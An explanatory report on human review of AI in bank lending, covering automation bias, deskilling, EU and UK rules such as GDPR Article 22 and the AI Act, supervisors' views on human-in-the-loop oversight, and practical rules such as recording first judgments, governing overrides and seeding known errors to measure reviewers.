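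Software can do some of this checking. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told American Banker that many outputs in trade accounting have a definite right answer, so a program can compare the settlement amount that an agent extracts with the entry in the ledger. Links from each claim to its source also save time. Neither method would reveal the missing tax letter, because no claim in the memo refers to it.

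Whether a thorough check is worth its cost depends on how much a missed error costs. Suppose one file in 200 contains a serious error, a proper check catches 90% of these errors and a skim catches 30%, and staff time costs 60 euros an hour. Over 200 files, skimming saves 500 hours, or 30,000 euros, and lets through an average of 0.6 more errors. Skimming is therefore cheaper if a missed error costs the bank less than 50,000 euros. With one error in 2,000 files, that threshold rises to 500,000 euros. As agents improve, the financial case for checking every file thoroughly gets weaker, except where a single mistake could cause an enormous loss. This calculation excludes customers' losses.

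### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers can recognize a bad credit memo partly because they used to write credit memos. The best-known recent evidence that such skill can fade comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres adopted it. Doctors found at least one growth of the type that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before adoption and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomized, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

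A case from accounting is closer to banking. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm whose accountants had relied for years on software that handled fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Only when the firm stopped using the software did it discover that its staff, without noticing, had forgotten how to do the work properly. We can't tell from one firm how common this is, but the same could happen to a bank whose agent fails.

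New staff may never learn the skill. Churchman worries that junior bankers will skip the training that builds judgment, much of which experienced colleagues pass on in person. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. A bank could likewise have trainees write their own assessment before they open the agent's draft, though this would use up some of the time the agent saves.

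### Fewer checks, done properly

If tired reviewers approve nearly everything, a bank may do better to trust a reliable agent with most files and check a small share thoroughly. The table applies the assumptions above to 10,000 files a year, 50 of which contain a serious error. A further assumption is that the bank can identify a high-risk tenth of the files that contains 60% of the errors.

| Arrangement | Hours of checking | Net hours saved | Errors caught | Errors missed |
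|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper check of every file | 30,000 | 10,000 | 45 | 5 |
| Skim of every file | 5,000 | 35,000 | 15 | 35 |
| Proper check of a random tenth | 3,000 | 37,000 | 4.5 | 45.5 |
| Proper check of the riskiest tenth | 3,000 | 37,000 | 27 | 23 |

Checking the riskiest files catches nearly twice as many errors as skimming everything, in less time. The reviewer would also encounter an error in about one in 33 files instead of one in 200. The advantage disappears if the riskiest tenth contains less than a third of the errors, and a bank may not know in advance which files are riskiest. An agent's statements of uncertainty could help identify them, but only if the bank has tested whether those statements coincide with mistakes.

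A random sample catches very few errors directly, but it is useful mainly because an agent may repeat the same mistake. If the agent misreads one kind of tax form, a single error in the sample can prompt the bank to check every other file with that form. Sultan Meghji, a former innovation chief at the US deposit insurer, told American Banker that the worst case is a model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months. Reviewers who see one plausible file at a time are unlikely to notice such a pattern. Sampling offers little protection against a single unusual mistake on a very large loan, so a bank would still want to check every loan above a certain size thoroughly.

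Coney's suggestions for keeping reviewers alert include planting errors and rotating the work between teams. Neither would preserve the skill of preparing a file, so staff would have to keep preparing some from scratch. Preparing 200 of the 10,000 files by hand would take roughly 800 hours, at four hours each. Comparing these with the agent's versions of the same files would also show what the agent tends to leave out.

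## What the law and supervisors ask of human reviewers

In German consumer lending, software already decides the clear applications, and staff review the doubtful ones most closely. Under European law, an applicant refused by software has rights that one refused by a person may not have.

### Green, yellow and red

In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about a million euros. They held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included representatives of SCHUFA, the main German credit bureau, and BaFin, the financial supervisor.

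A bank combines its own data on the applicant's income, spending and account history with an outside score, usually SCHUFA's. Its system then shows a traffic light. Staff should generally approve the loan if the light is green and reject it if it is red. Yellow means the system has reached no clear result, so a risk analyst takes over, considers further criteria and decides largely independently of the system.

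Front-desk staff have much less power. They help applicants fill in the form correctly, but they have no authority over the decision when the result is clear, according to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by the institute behind the study. But they can sometimes get round the system. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. The adviser had assumed the bank would never lend to them, until a colleague suggested processing the application by hand.

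Another adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system classified him as having no income because the form has no field for the payment or the pension date. Both are on paper, so neither is soft information.

The two accounts of the study differ on when front-desk staff can override recommendations. Züger and colleagues write that front-desk staff, and especially risk analysts, have a mandate to do so, while HIIG writes that the front desk can do so only in exceptional cases. This difference determines whether anyone in the branch can help an applicant who gets a red light.

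Discretion can also hurt applicants. One adviser complained that colleagues in the credit department turn down a sound business because the bank once had a default in the same sector. The study has no data on how loans turned out, so it can't show whether the exceptions staff make are mostly good.

Most of these systems apply fixed rules set by management and don't use machine learning, but some staff who used them every day called them AI, and some experts greatly overestimated what they could do. HIIG warns that people who misunderstand the system may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

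### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

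For years, credit bureaus argued that Article 22 did not apply to them because they only supplied a score and an employee at the bank made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that a credit-scoring company makes no decisions because its clients decide whether to lend (SCHUFA, C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

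The Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

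Züger and colleagues read the ruling broadly, to mean that a decision remains automated whenever a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. The case concerned an outside bureau, not a bank's own model, but Europe's data protection authorities had already taken a similar view in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. They wrote that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

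Applied to the traffic light, they suggest the following.

| Result | What staff do | Probable status under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The front desk completes the approval | Automated |
| Red | The front desk passes on the rejection | Automated, even though a person delivers it |
| Yellow | A risk analyst reassesses the application | Human, if the analyst forms an independent view |
| Any, processed by hand | An employee decides outside the system | Human |

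A bank may still automate the green and red cases if one of the exceptions applies and it offers the safeguards. A bank is worst off when it believes its employees are deciding but they are only passing on results. It pays for the reviewers and is still bound by Article 22, but has probably never told rejected applicants that they can ask for a real review.

The phrase "draws strongly" is awkward because it concerns how much the lender relies on a score, not whether that reliance is justified. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a high agreement rate can't show whether staff check the files. A bank would need other evidence that staff form their own view, such as records of the documents they opened and the reasons they wrote down. Raising the override rate just to look independent would be a mistake, because if the model is very good, most of the extra overrides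 would be wrong.

A newer law avoids the problem for many consumer loans. Under Article 18 of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The assessment need not be solely automated, so the consumer can obtain an explanation, express a view and request a review of the decision even if an employee was involved the first time. The directive generally covers loans of up to 100,000 euros and excludes mortgages, so the parents on leave would still depend on the older rule.

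### Reasons an applicant can use

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know what went wrong. The Court of Justice ruled on this issue in February 2025, in a case about the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know why.

The judges held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If a bureau considers some of this information a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs her interest in access against the bureau's interest in secrecy.

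Counterfactual explanations, such as "You would have been approved with one fewer loan", looked the most promising in Cau and Spano's experiment with loan applications. If the bank has to give the customer such an explanation, it could also show it to the employee reviewing the case. The man with the severance payment would presumably read that he needed a monthly income, and either he or the adviser could see at once what the system had missed.

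The ruling helps less when a relevant fact was never recorded, because an accurate account of how the model used the data won't mention it. Züger and colleagues are concerned that as banks automate further, applicants who fill in online forms will become responsible for describing their own unusual circumstances, without a front-desk employee to tell them what matters.

### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR gives applicants rights but hardly describes the reviewer's job. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes that job more fully. It classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as *high-risk*. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

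Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
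- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the bank to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system to help decide about them. Article 27 requires the bank to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and to describe in that assessment how human oversight will work.

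A front-desk employee who can't change a red light has no authority over that decision, so she would not satisfy Article 26 as its overseer. A risk analyst might, but only for the cases that reach her. A bank would therefore have to give someone authority over clear results too.

Many of the German systems may fall outside the Act. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules defined by people, which is how Züger and colleagues describe the traffic light. However, the external score used in the traffic light may come from a statistical model that the Act does cover. Article 22 of the GDPR makes no such distinction, so a rejection can count as automated whether it comes from simple rules or a neural network.

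The credit category covers only natural persons, so a loan to a bakery that is a limited company would not normally count. It also expressly excludes AI for detecting financial fraud. Analysts who work through thousands of false alarms are perhaps the bank employees most likely to stop looking closely, but Article 14 does not require the makers of their software to consider that risk. The GDPR can still apply if a bank automatically freezes a customer's account.

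From July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses an automated process in its money-laundering checks to decide whether to accept, refuse or drop a customer.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

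### Can a bank prove that its staff are aware?

An inspector could check most of the items in Article 14, such as whether staff have a button that overrides the score. Awareness of automation bias is harder to check because it is a state of mind, and it isn't obvious what would count as a breach. One wrong decision doesn't prove that an officer lacked this awareness, since attentive officers also make mistakes. Nor does a training certificate prove that she had it, since it shows only that she took a course.

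Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty to enable awareness of the bias falls on the provider, yet much of the bias arises from how and where people use the system, which the deployer controls. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't reduce a loan officer's queue or change her bonus. They question whether lawmakers should have regulated the risk of bias directly, and suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

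Awareness may not help much even where it exists, as the behaviour of the forewarned participants in Skitka's and the European Commission's experiments suggests.

The only reviewer error that Article 14 names is automation bias. It does not mention distrust, or the habit of accepting advice that matches one's own prejudices. An officer who overrides every approval of a young applicant may be breaking discrimination law, but she is using a power that the Act requires her to have, and Article 14 gives her employer no particular reason to look for the pattern. A rule against relying too much on the machine could even make unwarranted overrides seem like the safer mistake.

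### Supervisors have begun to doubt case-by-case review

Some financial supervisors were losing confidence in human review while lawmakers were writing it into statute. In February 2026, firms told the Bank of England that established ways of validating and controlling models were under strain as generative and agentic AI moved into core processes, according to *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026). In May, officials from the Bank and from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned human-in-the-loop review as a way to govern AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they considered checks on individual outputs inadequate for generative AI and thought it more important to retain overall accountability.

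Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central bankers' conference in Portugal that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic", as FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports. One reason is the time that approvals take. If an agent takes 200 steps to prepare one loan file and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each step, the approvals take an hour and 40 minutes.

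The FSB's draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), treats having a human in the loop as one option among several.

| Form of oversight | What people do | Example given in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims |
| AI in the loop | Stay in control while AI helps them monitor | Staff respond to automated alerts |
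| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot hands over a frustrated customer |
| Human in command | Set limits and decide how much autonomy to allow | AI agents |
| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the system | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Handle customers' appeals | Loan refusals |

Under the FSB's draft, oversight is meaningful rather than nominal if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Including incentive goes further than the AI Act, which requires competence, training, authority and support but does not mention pay. The draft suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions, and investigating both reviewers who approve everything and reviewers whose overrides point to a deeper problem with the system. It is the only one of these documents to treat too many overrides, as well as too few, as a warning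 sign. It is not binding, so a supervisor can't fine a bank for ignoring it.

*Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, describes the final version, published on 15 October. After consultation, the FSB asked for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that make an agent seek approval. It also dropped a recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees", saying that they "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. BNY calls its agents "digital employees", which is closer to the draft than to the final text. A manager who thinks of an agent as a colleague may expect it to make mistakes when tired or to ask when unsure, as a person would.

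Britain's Financial Conduct Authority commissioned a review of AI in retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles that people can have as AI becomes more autonomous.

1. The *operator* uses AI as a tool.
2. The *collaborator* plans and acts together with it.
3. In the *consultant* arrangement, the AI compares options and recommends one, and the person decides.
4. The *approver* authorizes actions that the AI has prepared.
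5. The *observer* monitors outcomes while the AI acts continuously within agreed limits.

A loan officer with a score on her screen is in the consultant arrangement, and a banker who signs an AI agent's credit memo is an approver. Mills expects many firms to move towards the observer end by 2030 and says that they will need "a clearer account of what human oversight actually involves". CMS's *The Mills Review*, a law firm's briefing, takes this to mean that a firm must say what the human in the loop does and how it records their challenges, rather than just state that there is one. The FCA followed in October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervision of firms.

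British law has moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits solely automated decisions more widely, with safeguards, but defines them as decisions without *meaningful* human involvement. A bank in London can therefore automate more freely than one in Frankfurt, but it still can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding a token human review.

American regulators have concentrated on the models banks use. Guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in 2011 asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people with the standing to get a model changed. These people review the model's overall performance, not individual loan decisions. The agencies revised the guidance in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI outside its scope. Rejected applicants in the United States have long had a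 right to specific reasons for the rejection, but they have no general federal right to have a person decide.

Since 2018, Singapore's monetary authority has relied on principles under which a suitable person inside the firm should approve the use of AI in decisions, and customers should be able to appeal and ask for a review. In November 2025, it proposed broader guidelines on AI risk, which include human oversight among several controls that firms would apply in proportion to the risk.

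Hong Kong's regulator, the HKMA, has gone furthest in supporting human review. In August 2024, it told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of using generative AI with customers, and to let customers opt out of it where practicable. A bank could follow both this guidance and the Bank of England's position, because they address different situations. The HKMA was concerned with new systems whose answers could mislead a customer, and Breeden with every action of an autonomous agent. The bank could review each output at first, then only samples once it knows how often the system is wrong. But someone would have to decide when the early stage is over, and the bank could save money by ending it before there is enough evidence of the error rate.

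### Does a duty of oversight excuse bad systems?

The most serious objection to these rules is that they could make matters worse. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms in the public sector. His argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. The policies allow institutions to use algorithms in important decisions on condition that people oversee them.
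2. That condition protects the public only if the overseers can detect and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. Research shows that people mostly can't do this reliably, even with explanations or training.
4. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures the public and lets those who build and buy the algorithm pass the blame to front-line staff.
5. The policies therefore legitimize flawed algorithms without making them safe.

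The description of the policies fits Article 22 of the GDPR well, since the restriction on solely automated decisions no longer applies once a lender adds a meaningful human decision. It fits the AI Act less well, because providers of credit-scoring systems will also have to meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, even if a competent person oversees the system.

People may also want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. Züger and colleagues draw on the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who list nine roles for the human in the loop, including protecting the dignity of the person affected. A refused applicant may want someone to hear her out even if the answer stays the same. That is a real benefit, but lawmakers who present oversight as protection against wrong decisions can't cite this benefit instead when the protection fails.

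The evidence is most divided on whether people can correct an algorithm. The phishing analysts often accepted a false "harmless" verdict, while Allegheny County's call workers and the microloan evaluators did correct some of the algorithm's errors. Green's premise is too strong as a general claim about people, but it is about right for reviewers who have thin files, long queues and no feedback. The laws do little to prevent those conditions.

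The experiment at the German savings bank gives some support to the claim about false reassurance, since customers followed advice more when it carried a banker's name. But it tested only investment advice, and doesn't show that regulators or the public accept worse algorithms because a person is nominally in charge.

Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency that wants to use an algorithm to show first that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the case. Private banks face no such public review. The nearest equivalent would be a supervisor who asks for test results before accepting human review as a safeguard. The FSB's advice to assess whether overseers are effective is a step towards that.

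One reply to Green is that reviewers catch some errors that would otherwise go through. No rule in the bank's system, for example, would have helped the man with the severance payment. But reviewers reduce errors overall only if they catch more than they create, and few institutions have measured both. The reply is a much stronger argument for keeping a person available for unusual cases than for requiring a signature on every file.

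Another argument is that an algorithm can't be held accountable for its mistakes, so a named person must be. British banks already work this way. The Senior Managers Regime, mentioned in Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), makes named executives responsible for particular parts of a firm. The Mills Review found that no firm wanted to change this model, though many were unsure how to comply with it as they automate.

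This second reply is sound, but it doesn't support the kind of oversight that Green attacks, because the named person doesn't have to be the one who reviews the loan. Züger and colleagues argue that people in the loop shouldn't carry liability unless they have the means to influence the outcome, and a front-desk employee facing a red light has almost no influence. The executive who chose the model, set the reviewers' targets and decided how many reviewers to employ has much more. Holding that executive responsible is close to what the officials in Alexander's article seem to want, and it would work even at a bank where nobody checks individual cases. But a supervisor would have to trace a customer's loss back to one of the executive's decisions, which Mills expects to become harder as models change and banks depend more on outside suppliers.

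## Rules a bank can set for joint decisions

The executive responsible for a bank's lending can set a written policy for how staff and the AI share the work. The policy can cover each stage of handling a loan file, from who gets it to how the bank later finds out whether the decision was right. Researchers have tested only some of the possible rules in lending.

| Rule | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
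|---|---|---|
| Assign cases by cost, uncertainty and staff knowledge | Real loans for the value of staff knowledge; fact-checking and image tasks for the rest | Nobody sees most mistakes in automated cases |
| Record a first judgment before showing the AI's | Simulated loans with laypeople; medicine and other fields | Time, and a second officer if disagreements need one |
| Require reasons for overrides | Real loans, indirectly; second signatures are mostly advice | Paperwork that can discourage good overrides |
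| Measure both kinds of error | Medical experiments with planted errors; ordinary statistics | Staff time and some loan losses |
| Limit workloads, rotate staff, train on known failures | Mostly advice | More staff |
| Don't pay for speed or agreement | Real loans | Slower approvals |
| Set conditions for suspending the model | Advice | Delays for customers |

A trial at a commercial bank may fill some of the gaps. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) is a registered experiment with 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications. Half the officers get an AI assistant trained on the bank's past loans. The trial will compare them with unassisted officers and with the AI alone, and is due to end in September 2027. The registration doesn't mention varying the rules under which officers use the assistant.

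### Assign each case

A bank can let the AI decide an application, have an officer review the AI's recommendation, or leave the case to staff. The choice should depend partly on what a mistake costs. If the AI is wrong on 3% of clear applications and a reviewer catches 40% of those errors, she catches an average of 1.2 errors in 100 reviews. If each review takes an hour and a half and her time costs 60 euros an hour, the 100 reviews cost 9,000 euros, or 7,500 euros per error caught, even if she never overrides a correct recommendation. Review is therefore too expensive for most 10,000-euro loans but well worth the cost for a 200,000-euro loan.

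Second, a bank should consider how uncertain the model is. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's estimate and decided every case themselves were right 72.3% of the time. When the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest, accuracy rose to 74.9%, and the average human time per statement fell from about 45 seconds to 20. The best arrangement would assign people 45.5% of statements with GPT-4o but only 13.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a bank should redo its assignments whenever it changes models.

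A lender also has to decide which cases count as uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which peaks at an estimate of 50%. That suits fact-checking, where an estimate of 50% is the least informative, but a lender's hardest decisions are at its break-even point, a repayment chance of about 83% at the five-to-one costs used earlier. A lender that used entropy to choose cases for review would send officers many applicants it should plainly refuse and automate some of its closest decisions. Sargeant and colleagues also warn that a model's probabilities can be accurate for applicants as a whole but wrong for particular groups, so the bank should check, for each group, whether about 80% of borrowers with scores near 80% repay.

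The system should decide which cases go to a person. The Future Skills Centre describes an experiment with images in which the best results came from an AI that passed a case to a person when it was uncertain. People who chose which images to hand to the AI chose badly, even when they tried hard, because they misjudged which ones were difficult. But a loan officer sometimes learns things that the system has no access to. A reasonable but untested compromise is to let staff add any case to human review but not remove one.

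The third consideration is what information staff have that the AI lacks. In the mathematical model by Amin and colleagues, if the person and the AI have nearly the same information, it is best to automate as soon as the AI is more accurate than the person. If their information overlaps less, the AI needs a larger lead in accuracy to justify automating. Chen and colleagues' findings from the Zhejiang lender's records are consistent with this, as officers added more to profits when they used soft information. A bank should therefore send its officers the businesses they can find something out about. It could leave a case entirely to staff when the model has almost no relevant data, as with a firm in its first months of trading.

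For documents drafted by AI agents, a bank can choose an acceptable error rate and automate as much as possible while keeping errors below it. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method for this that relies on experts first evaluating the AI's answers. The method suits memos better than credit decisions, because an expert can establish whether a memo misstates a firm's revenue but not whether the firm will repay.

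### Record a first judgment

A bank could have the officer record a provisional decision before seeing the AI recommendation, which the usual screen shows along with the file. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested both arrangements in 2019 on 732 online participants, who estimated the chance of default on real past loans. The table shows the participants' average accuracy, scored as 1 (perfect) minus the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

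| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.757 |
| AI's estimate at once | 0.802 |
| AI's estimate after recording their own | 0.813 |
| AI's estimate at once, then the outcome of each loan | 0.779 |
| *For comparison: the AI alone* | *0.823* |

Recording a judgment first helped a little. Part of the benefit probably came from practice in comparing their own forecasts with the AI's on earlier loans, because these participants' first estimates already scored 0.799, far better than those of people who never saw the AI. They still did slightly worse than the AI alone, and they were laypeople with only the seven facts that the AI had.

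Having people make their own prediction before seeing the AI's estimate also reduced racial bias in a parallel task about criminal defendants. When the AI's estimate was higher than people's own, it raised their predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it, the gap between Black and white defendants was 0.38 when people saw the estimate at once and 0.07 when they made their own prediction first.

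Requiring a first judgment is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, a prompt or delay that makes people think before they accept an answer. In the experiment described in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. It was most helpful to people who enjoy demanding thought, but people tended to like and trust the systems they performed better with less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption adds mental effort and can make performance worse. Officers who have to fill in several boxes on every file may also start pasting in the same answers each time.

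Making a first judgment may also make an officer less willing to change their mind. In the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, none of them on lending, people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched only 34% of the time when the AI was right. The paper proposes leaving the disagreement to a second person, who sees neither answer. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice themselves. Accuracy still improved overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

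If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of this arrangement is

*ha* + *h*²(1−*a*) + *h*(1−*h*)*a*.

In the first term, the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan staff were right 68% of the time without AI, and their AI was right 82% of the time. With those figures, the formula gives an accuracy of 82%, which would be 8 points better than the staff's best result with a yes-or-no signal but no better than the AI alone. A second officer would also have to decide 38% of the files. Actual accuracy would probably be below 82%, because two officers who read the same facts tend to make the same mistakes.

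The second officer is therefore worth paying for mainly where the bank needs a human decision or the officers have their own information. The extra benefit may also shrink once the bank has automated its clear cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal statistical combination of people's estimates and the AI's would have been right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than dividing the cases between people and the AI. However, those people had seen the AI's estimate before giving their own.

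A first judgment is independent only if nothing on the screen reveals the AI's result. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the AI's result was already visible in radiologists' lists of scans. Some radiologists read the scans marked "normal" in one program and then switched to another for the rest. A bank that hides the score but sorts the queue by risk would create the same problem.

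### Govern overrides

The policy should name the people who may override the system and give them the power to carry out their decisions. At the German banks that HIIG describes, front-desk staff could refer any unusual case to a risk analyst, who would decide it.

The record of an override should contain the original recommendation and score, the officer's first judgment, the final decision, and the reason and evidence for it. The reason should name a fact about this applicant that the model lacks or has wrong. "The owner's invoices were late because her largest customer changed banks" would be acceptable if a document supports it, but "risky sector" would not. The Zhejiang data support this rule indirectly, since officers' changes earned more when their comments explained a lawsuit or an odd cash flow. But nobody there tested a requirement to give such reasons, and officers who have to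 give them may just get better at writing them. A language model can also write a convincing reason in seconds, so the supporting evidence matters more than how well the reason is written.

Because a default usually costs more than a lost customer, a bank could require a second person to agree before an officer turns a refusal into an approval. But the microloan evaluators helped mainly by correcting wrongful rejections, and a three-day wait for a signature could discourage officers from making such corrections. Requiring the second person only for larger loans would limit the delay to cases where a default would cost the most.

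The second person should decide before seeing the first officer's view. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* provides some evidence for this by comparing scans that an AI read first with scans that a radiologist read first. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of the second reader deciding correctly were about twice as high if the AI had made the mistake. People may find it harder to contradict a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the setting used. Second opinions can also create more work than planned. In another screening trial cited in the paper, replacing one of two radiologists with AI halved the independent human readings but increased disputed cases by 38%.

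If only overrides require a reason and a signature, accepting the recommendation becomes the quickest way to finish a file. The bank should therefore also ask officers for their evidence on a random sample of acceptances. These checks can also catch cases where an officer and the model made the same mistake, which rules about overrides miss.

### Measure both errors

A bank can measure how often reviewers accept bad recommendations by planting known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in the review queue. Someone takes an old file, introduces a mistake, such as leaving out a debt, and puts the file in the queue with the wrong recommendation that results. The system must withdraw the file before any decision reaches a customer. Some seeded files should contain correct recommendations that look odd, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

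Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, or 80%. The 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.11,

or 11 percentage points either way. The true catch rate could plausibly be anything from about 69% to 91%. Halving the margin would take 200 seeded errors. The results also say very little about individuals. An officer who really catches 80% of errors would still miss two or more out of five about one time in four, so a bank shouldn't rank its staff on five files each.

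Seeded errors make mistakes in the queue more common, which can also make reviewers look better than they are. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more extreme example from medicine, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI that were wrong on 12 of 40 scans. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows how strongly wrong suggestions can sway reviewers, but a bank's AI is unlikely to be wrong on 12 files in 40.

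In *blind double review*, a second officer judges a sample of files without seeing the AI recommendation or the first decision. Nobody has to invent mistakes for the review, so it can uncover kinds of error that the bank hadn't thought of. But when the two officers disagree, the bank still has to find out which one is right. A third officer can settle a question of fact, such as whether there was an unpaid tax bill, but the bank can find out whether the borrower would repay only by making the loan and waiting.

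| AI recommendation | Officer's decision | Does the bank see whether the applicant repays? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Approve | Reject | No |
| Reject | Approve | Yes |
| Reject | Reject | No |

When an officer changes a refusal to an approval, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repaid, but changing an approval to a refusal can never be proved wrong because no loan is made. Researchers usually have to work around the same missing outcomes. Green and Chen could score every forecast in their experiment only because a lender had granted all the loans.

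The most direct solution is to approve a random few of the loans that the AI recommends but officers want to refuse. If a default loses five times what a repaid loan earns, and 80% of these borrowers repay, ten such loans gain eight units and lose ten. The test is cheap, but it needs many loans and can take years. Fifty loans with an 80% repayment rate would leave the same uncertainty of plus or minus 11 points, a range that includes the break-even rate of 83%, so the bank still wouldn't know whether the officers had been right to refuse. It would also be lending to people whom an officer expects to struggle, so it should keep the loans small and exclude anyone whose file shows clear signs of hardship.

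### Protect reviewers' attention

A bank should base its workload limit on how long a proper check takes. If a file needs an hour and a half and an officer has six productive hours a day, her limit is four files a day. No lending experiment shows how many files reviewers can check before they begin to miss more errors, so a bank would itself have to compare catch rates at different workloads.

Rotation between teams is also only advice. Coney, the consultant quoted by Crosman, would also assign a different "AI skeptic" each week to look for mistakes and have outside experts do occasional reviews. Rotation has a drawback in business lending, because a team loses an officer's knowledge of local firms when she moves on. Moving staff between kinds of task while they keep their customers would avoid some of that loss.

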